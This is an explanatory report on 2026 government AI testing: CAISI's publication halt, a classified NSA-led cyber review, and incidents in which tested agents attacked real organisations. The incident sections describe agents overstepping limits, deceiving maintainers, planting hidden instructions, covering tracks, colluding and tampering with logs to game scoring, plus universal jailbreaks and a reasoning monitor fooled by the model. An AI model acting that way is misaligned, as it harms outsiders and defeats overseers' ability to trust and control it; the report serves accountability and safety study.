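In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The same month, President Trump ordered a classified process for deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking. The administration has said little about why it stopped publication. CAISI kept publishing results for Chinese models, however.

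### What CAISI used to publish

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the evaluation compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the results describe the models without any filters the company adds. The Chinese models were furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks.

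The safeguards differed even more. NIST (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to promote American products. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, describing the results as preliminary and saying it was not endorsing any model.

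CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and again combined ability tests with a political measure, which it called a "CCP alignment score". In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found the model to be the most capable Chinese one it had assessed, but about eight months behind the best American ones.

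CAISI compares models across many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. NIST scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds (10 to the power of 460/400). If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

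A single score hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems (97% to 100%) but scored far lower on a set of difficult hacking challenges (32% to 71%).

In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

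### The instruction to stop

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt in June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. His office later asked American companies to hold new models back from Britain's AISI. Officials disagreed about the new arrangements, and some thought Trump's order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

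An official explanation is hard to find. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June about the reported halt. His office announced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) and argued that publication helped America's competitive position. In August, members of Congress were still asking about the halt. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre that the Associated Press sent in November.

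On 17 July, CAISI nevertheless published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) even includes scores for American models, among them Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
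|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | Not given | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The browser test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. CAISI gave each model a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, then measured how powerful an attack the model could build. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, but left their refusal training in place, so the American results may still understate what those models can do.

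The report also shows why independent results are useful. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But on CAISI's private software test, which could not have leaked into the training data, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's DeepSeek report. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were only about four points apart.

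CAISI found a weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards too. The model refused most requests that were openly malicious, but never refused any of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Six days later, CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for making the weights available to download. Defenders could therefore learn something about the model before attackers could run their own copies.

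Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting these tasks.

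CAISI and AISI called these results preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from one benchmark. GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. Different test settings could easily explain this small inconsistency, but outsiders can ask about it only because both figures are public.

### What was the halt for?

The July reports make it unlikely that the government simply considered hacking scores too dangerous to publish. After the halt, CAISI published Mythos Preview's result for building attacks, the score most likely to be too sensitive.

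CAISI could have innocent reasons for still publishing evaluations of Chinese models. It needs no confidential agreement to test an open-weight model, and a report on the model's weak safeguards can warn American businesses that might use it. Reports that show Chinese models trailing American ones also suit an administration that wants to sell American AI abroad.

Even these reports seem to have become narrower. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cited reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and argued that this left the government less able to judge those models (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report fits this complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards but has no section on political narratives.

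CAISI was not regularly publishing reports on American models before the halt in June, so the halt changed less for those models than the news suggested. The list of CAISI's work kept by NIST, its parent institute, includes no separate report on an American model after the joint British and American tests of late 2024. Most of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 never became public. The halt did, however, make it much less likely that CAISI would begin a regular series of reports on American models.

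The best explanation is probably a change in who controls the testing. The order of 2 June gave security agencies and the Treasury the leading role in judging AI models' hacking ability. A civilian centre that published its own assessments could have contradicted theirs. This is an inference from the timing and the disagreements Gizmodo describes, and an unpublished security reason could also have contributed.

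### Executive Order 14409

The order includes several measures on AI and cybersecurity, among them a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Its third section, on testing, gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" (Federal Register, 2026). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model qualifies.

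The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in this process, through the director of NIST. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can help choose those partners, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review. The shorter period delays companies less but gives testers less time to draw out a model's abilities.

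Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the section of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. Under the order, a company can therefore ignore the process and release its model, but it may hesitate because the government has other powers over it, such as export controls.

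Suppose a company finishes a model and asks for a review. The NSA runs the classified tests, and its director decides that the model is covered. The company may learn the result, because the order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". But the clause does not define "appropriate" or mention sharing assessments with the public, so the public might never learn that the review took place unless the company announced it.

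The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it is a poor explanation for the lack of published results on other abilities. NIST still assigns the Commerce centre to lead unclassified evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The new cyber benchmark does not require the centre to withhold a short verdict on a model's biology results.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and the White House said it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported two days later, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

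On 7 August, the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four government bodies for the framework and related records. The White House science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. By the start of September, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged their requests, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

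The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and that it was doing so without congressional oversight or legal authority. The second claim goes further than the public evidence supports, because the order describes a voluntary process. But the order's text can't show whether the process was voluntary in practice, which is partly why the group wanted the records.

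The government soon handed over 132 pages. They revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws
- documents identifying the trusted partners
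- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of its AI framework records, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the previous month. The government did supply an index of the withheld records, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

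The government cited three exemptions for that document. One protects classified information, another protects information that a different law makes secret, and the third mainly protects internal advice and legal communications. Classification could well justify removing a numerical threshold or a description of the tests. The exemption for internal advice fits a draft, such as the May version of the executive order also listed in the index, better than it fits a framework the White House has called finished.

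The government also said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to accept for the whole framework, because a company deciding whether to volunteer needs to know how to apply, how long the review takes and what happens to its confidential information, and an attacker would gain little from those details. The index is not enough to judge whether the refusal is lawful, because it contains only the government's side.

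### The centre in November 2026

The centre lost much of its independence while its publications were in dispute. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director but lost the job four days later, when the White House intervened. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It also says that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

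The next director resigned after a few months. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News on 8 November reports that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was filling in. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

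The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has sponsored a bill to establish it permanently in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Its budget limits how many models it can test and how realistic the tests are. AISI's hardest cyber range alone took months to build.

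Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised an October article in The Information, similarly reported that three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

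Both readings of this change are plausible. Officials who work closer to the president may get more money and find it easier to act on a worrying result. But they would answer to Cairncross, who helped stop the centre's publications, and to an administration that has quarrelled with one of the companies whose models they test. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because so few findings are published.

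The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in mid-August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Other guidance covers how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Other testers can use this work to improve their methods, but the public can't learn from it whether a new American model is dangerous.

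### Is the secrecy justified?

The government has good reasons to classify some of the process. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that no company knows about, and it can build realistic tests from them only if the tests stay secret. Secrecy also keeps the test tasks out of training data. A published threshold could encourage a developer to release a model that scored just below it, and a list of covered models would show foreign intelligence services which ones were most worth stealing.

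These reasons apply to the tasks, the threshold and perhaps the names of unreleased models, but they are weaker for the rules of the process. The EU has published detailed rules on how its officials can demand access to a model, and these do not reveal what the officials will test.

Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the process can check the standard the NSA applies. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could go on sale without extra protection. If it treated two similar models differently, a rival company might suspect favouritism but could not prove it. The NSA also uses software flaws for its own intelligence work, so protecting the public is not its only interest in powerful hacking models.

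A secret test can also go out of date without outsiders knowing. When two OpenAI models mastered AISI's hardest cyber range, AISI published the result, so everyone could see that AISI needed a harder test. If models mastered the classified benchmark, the NSA might replace it promptly, or it might keep relying on scores that no longer distinguished one model from another.

Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy. Singh did not say how such experts might check a classified standard, but independent assessors with security clearances could examine the classified tasks, check that the NSA had applied the threshold consistently, and publish a conclusion without the details. METR did something similar for Anthropic when it read an unredacted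 risk report, and its questions led the company to correct a mistake.

METR's experience also shows how the idea could fail. In its 2026 trial, a developer could at first withdraw without the public knowing. A government that chose the assessors, controlled their clearances and could block their reports would have at least as much power over them. The assessors would need the right to disagree publicly, fixed terms so that officials could not dismiss them for it, and funding that did not depend on the agency they were checking.

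There are also few people who understand advanced AI, know how to attack computer networks and can get a high-level clearance. Many of them have worked for the companies or for the NSA. As with the EU's outside experts, strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude some of the best candidates, so it might be more practical to have people with different backgrounds work together and disclose their connections.

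Independent assessment would improve confidence in the secret tests, but it would take time to set up. The White House could much sooner release the non-sensitive parts of its seven-page framework and regularly publish how many models it had reviewed and how many it had designated. The Commerce centre could also resume publishing short verdicts on American models after their release. CAISI's July report, which included scores for Mythos Preview, showed that the centre can do this without publishing working attacks.

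## What happens when a test itself causes an incident?

In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability attacked real people and companies. The testers stopped the tests, contacted those affected and usually published an account within about a week of learning what had happened. But some attacks went unnoticed for months, and some of the first accounts were incomplete or too reassuring.

### The July incident at AISI

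In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

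In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, wrote to the project's maintainers under false names and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

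The attack failed because people were careful. A maintainer refused to accept the code, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas gave the warning. AISI found no real-world harm from the attack. But a diagram from its technical report, described by Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a user who was suspicious of the code was testing it.

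GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) explains that the model registered accounts with outside services and used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would attack outsiders on its own, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so one agent's misconduct could make later misconduct easier.

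AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Before publishing its report on 4 August, it worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there. OpenAI says it heard about the incident only on 3 August, six days after the discovery. That was a long delay, given that other testers might have been using OpenAI's model in similar conditions.

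### Why did the agents attack outsiders?

AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had supplied the wrong instructions, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the range. Some agents with the right instructions also attacked outsiders, so this can't be the whole explanation. The prompt listed the simulated networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

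Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had switched off the classifiers and put no limits on the network. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier pointed out that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had published its exact prompt. After reading the prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them.

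AISI's later experiments partly support that view. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the most serious run in a simulation, starting from the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

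When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 samples. The clear instruction made a large difference, as one would expect from Schneier's explanation. But with so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, and any rate in that range is far too high for a test that someone may run hundreds of times. The model might have obeyed more reliably if the instruction had been in the original prompt instead of its own notes.

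Newer models are not always safer in this respect. In a simulation based on another incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. By contrast, AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations may not reliably predict real behaviour, though, because the model may detect that its target is fake.

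AISI planned an independent review by METR and was sharing the transcripts with it in October. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incident by early December.

### Incidents in the companies' tests

AISI's incident was one of several that summer. From 7 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

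Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

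In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In another incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

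Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-in. OpenAI's public disclosure of one incident had led Anthropic to find others that the victims had missed.

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They showed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million most likely to show internet access.

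On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated. One model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this incident on 4 August, in the same post as its account of AISI's incident.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

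| Incident | When it happened | First public account | What that account left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 7–13 July | OpenAI, 21 July | The scale, with about 700 agents attacking |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | AISI, 4 August | The names of the project and the student |
| Three incidents with Claude models | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | The victims' names, and that one model had deleted records |
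| OpenAI models tested by Irregular | Not given | OpenAI, 4 August | The date of the test and which models took part |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | Anthropic, 9 September | A full analysis |

The delay came mainly from failing to notice an attack. Anthropic took six days to publish its first three incidents after finding them, about as long as AISI took. But the public learned of the January incident more than seven months after it happened.

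### How far could readers trust the first accounts?

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all published their own reports, and they had good reasons to leave out some details. Naming a company that a model has just broken into could attract other attackers. A maintainer who has already dealt with fake accounts may not want press attention as well.

The explanations were less reliable than the basic facts. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Experiments had shown that Mythos 5 tended to dismiss evidence that its targets were real, and that clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

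The later account also made some of the facts look worse. Anthropic had first reported that Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The research model's decision to stop looked less reassuring too, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run.

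Anthropic said its first analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing them quickly was still right, because it let other developers check their own tests sooner. But Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July without deciding so early whether the model or the test was mainly at fault.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack also grew. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

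In a summary of the team's findings, its Redwood member, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, including by tampering with logs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had suggested only one or two attackers.

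OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model involved was a research prototype the company never intended to release. A public system card might therefore never have described it. METR stated that, except where METR noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement helps readers judge the redactions, but three people had only six days to study the behaviour of more than a thousand agents.

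METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. As with AISI's incident, METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Until it does, readers must rely mostly on accounts from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests.

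### Can a test be both realistic and safe?

Removing safeguards and allowing internet access both help testers measure what a model could do for a real attacker. But they make it easier for the model to harm someone outside the test, who has not agreed to that risk.

AISI could have avoided much of the risk without losing much realism. The agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and AISI could have supplied approved copies without letting the agents create accounts or contact strangers. It already limited internet access in all its other evaluations. To test whether a model can deceive a software maintainer, AISI could use a simulated maintainer or a volunteer. Either would be less realistic than an unsuspecting person, but testers have no right to use people in a test without their knowledge.

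Cutting off the internet is not enough by itself. Irregular's environment was supposed to be isolated but wasn't, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated one. Telling a model that it has no internet access can make an isolation failure more dangerous, because the model then has a reason to treat every real system it finds as fake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording is still a clear instruction even if the test environment is set up incorrectly.

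Live monitoring can stop an attack that gets past the other protections. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor should therefore also check which systems the model contacts, whatever reasons the model gives. At AISI, unusual network traffic revealed the attack.

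### What testers have changed

With support from the NCSC, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reviewed how it designs them. It completed these changes before it resumed most of its testing. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and AISI has added checks that the model can solve the task by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

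Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them under new conditions by the end of August. It asks testers to isolate the model by default, confirm the task is solvable, state what the model may and may not attack, and stop any run that goes beyond those limits. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before a test, so they can find weaknesses before hundreds of unsupervised runs begin.

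OpenAI promised to review its process for approving internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests. Irregular is writing guidance based on its own incidents. On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises them to practise emergency shutdowns and give agents only temporary credentials that testers can quickly revoke.

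These measures are mostly voluntary. AISI offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help companies develop common standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements on them. Anthropic has more leverage over its testers because it can refuse them access to an unreleased model.

That leverage can protect outsiders, but it also gives a developer influence over tests that are meant to be independent. If a tester wants to use the internet, for example, Anthropic will work with it to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope. A company could use the same process to block a test that might embarrass it. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing any restriction a developer places on a test and explaining how it might affect the result.

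## Do government tests change what companies do?

Government tests have led AI companies to repair their safeguards, once within a working day. But no company appears to have cancelled or postponed a release because of what a government tester found. The US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but neither restriction appears to have resulted from a government test.

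### The repairs of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with CAISI and AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

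The repair was quick but came after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system worked, and then attacked the version customers were already using.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. AISI began attacking them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many led to a fix.

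According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. AISI could still defeat them at the end, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's classifiers. Both institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found more weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic patched some of them. When the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many forbidden requests, Anthropic redesigned the system instead of blocking only that method. The redesign is better evidence of influence than the patches because it took more work and also protected against related attacks.

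The companies chose which findings to describe in these accounts and had little reason to mention any they had failed to fix. The accounts are good evidence that the tests led to fixes, but not that the companies fixed everything the testers found.

### What AISI's findings changed in 2026

At least two 2026 releases, both from OpenAI, followed the same pattern. According to The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

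AISI also tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

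OpenAI had a reasonable argument for releasing the model anyway. Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw at once which messages the system had flagged. OpenAI also expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, so it tries to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources.

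However, OpenAI also explains that its cyber safeguards concentrate on universal jailbreaks. A serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon find the attack impractical. AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but it still judged them good enough for release.

| Models or product | What the government testers found | What the company did | Who vouches for it |
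|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI: two security flaws | Fixed both within one business day | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI: more than a dozen problems with biological safeguards | Changed the product, enforcement and classifiers | OpenAI, which also relays AISI's view |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | CAISI and AISI: several weaknesses in classifiers | Patched some and redesigned the system after one | Anthropic |
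| GPT-5.5 (2026) | AISI: a universal jailbreak | Updated the safeguards | AISI, which could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | AISI: universal jailbreaks in every round | Worked to block the ones AISI reported | OpenAI |

In all five cases, the company changed its safeguards, but none of the cases shows that a finding changed the release date or who could use the model.

### The order against Fable 5

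The US government's most forceful intervention came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

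Government testing before launch had not prevented this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On launch day, however, the head of AISI's red team announced "substantial progress" towards one, and SiliconANGLE (2026) linked that announcement to the order.

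Anthropic later gave a different explanation in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the other models.

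The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. That statement gives little information about what had been wrong with the model.

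CAISI's assessment makes the order harder to understand. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department shut down a model whose original safeguards impressed its own testers. But CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI found.

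### Did voluntary testing become a form of approval?

On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

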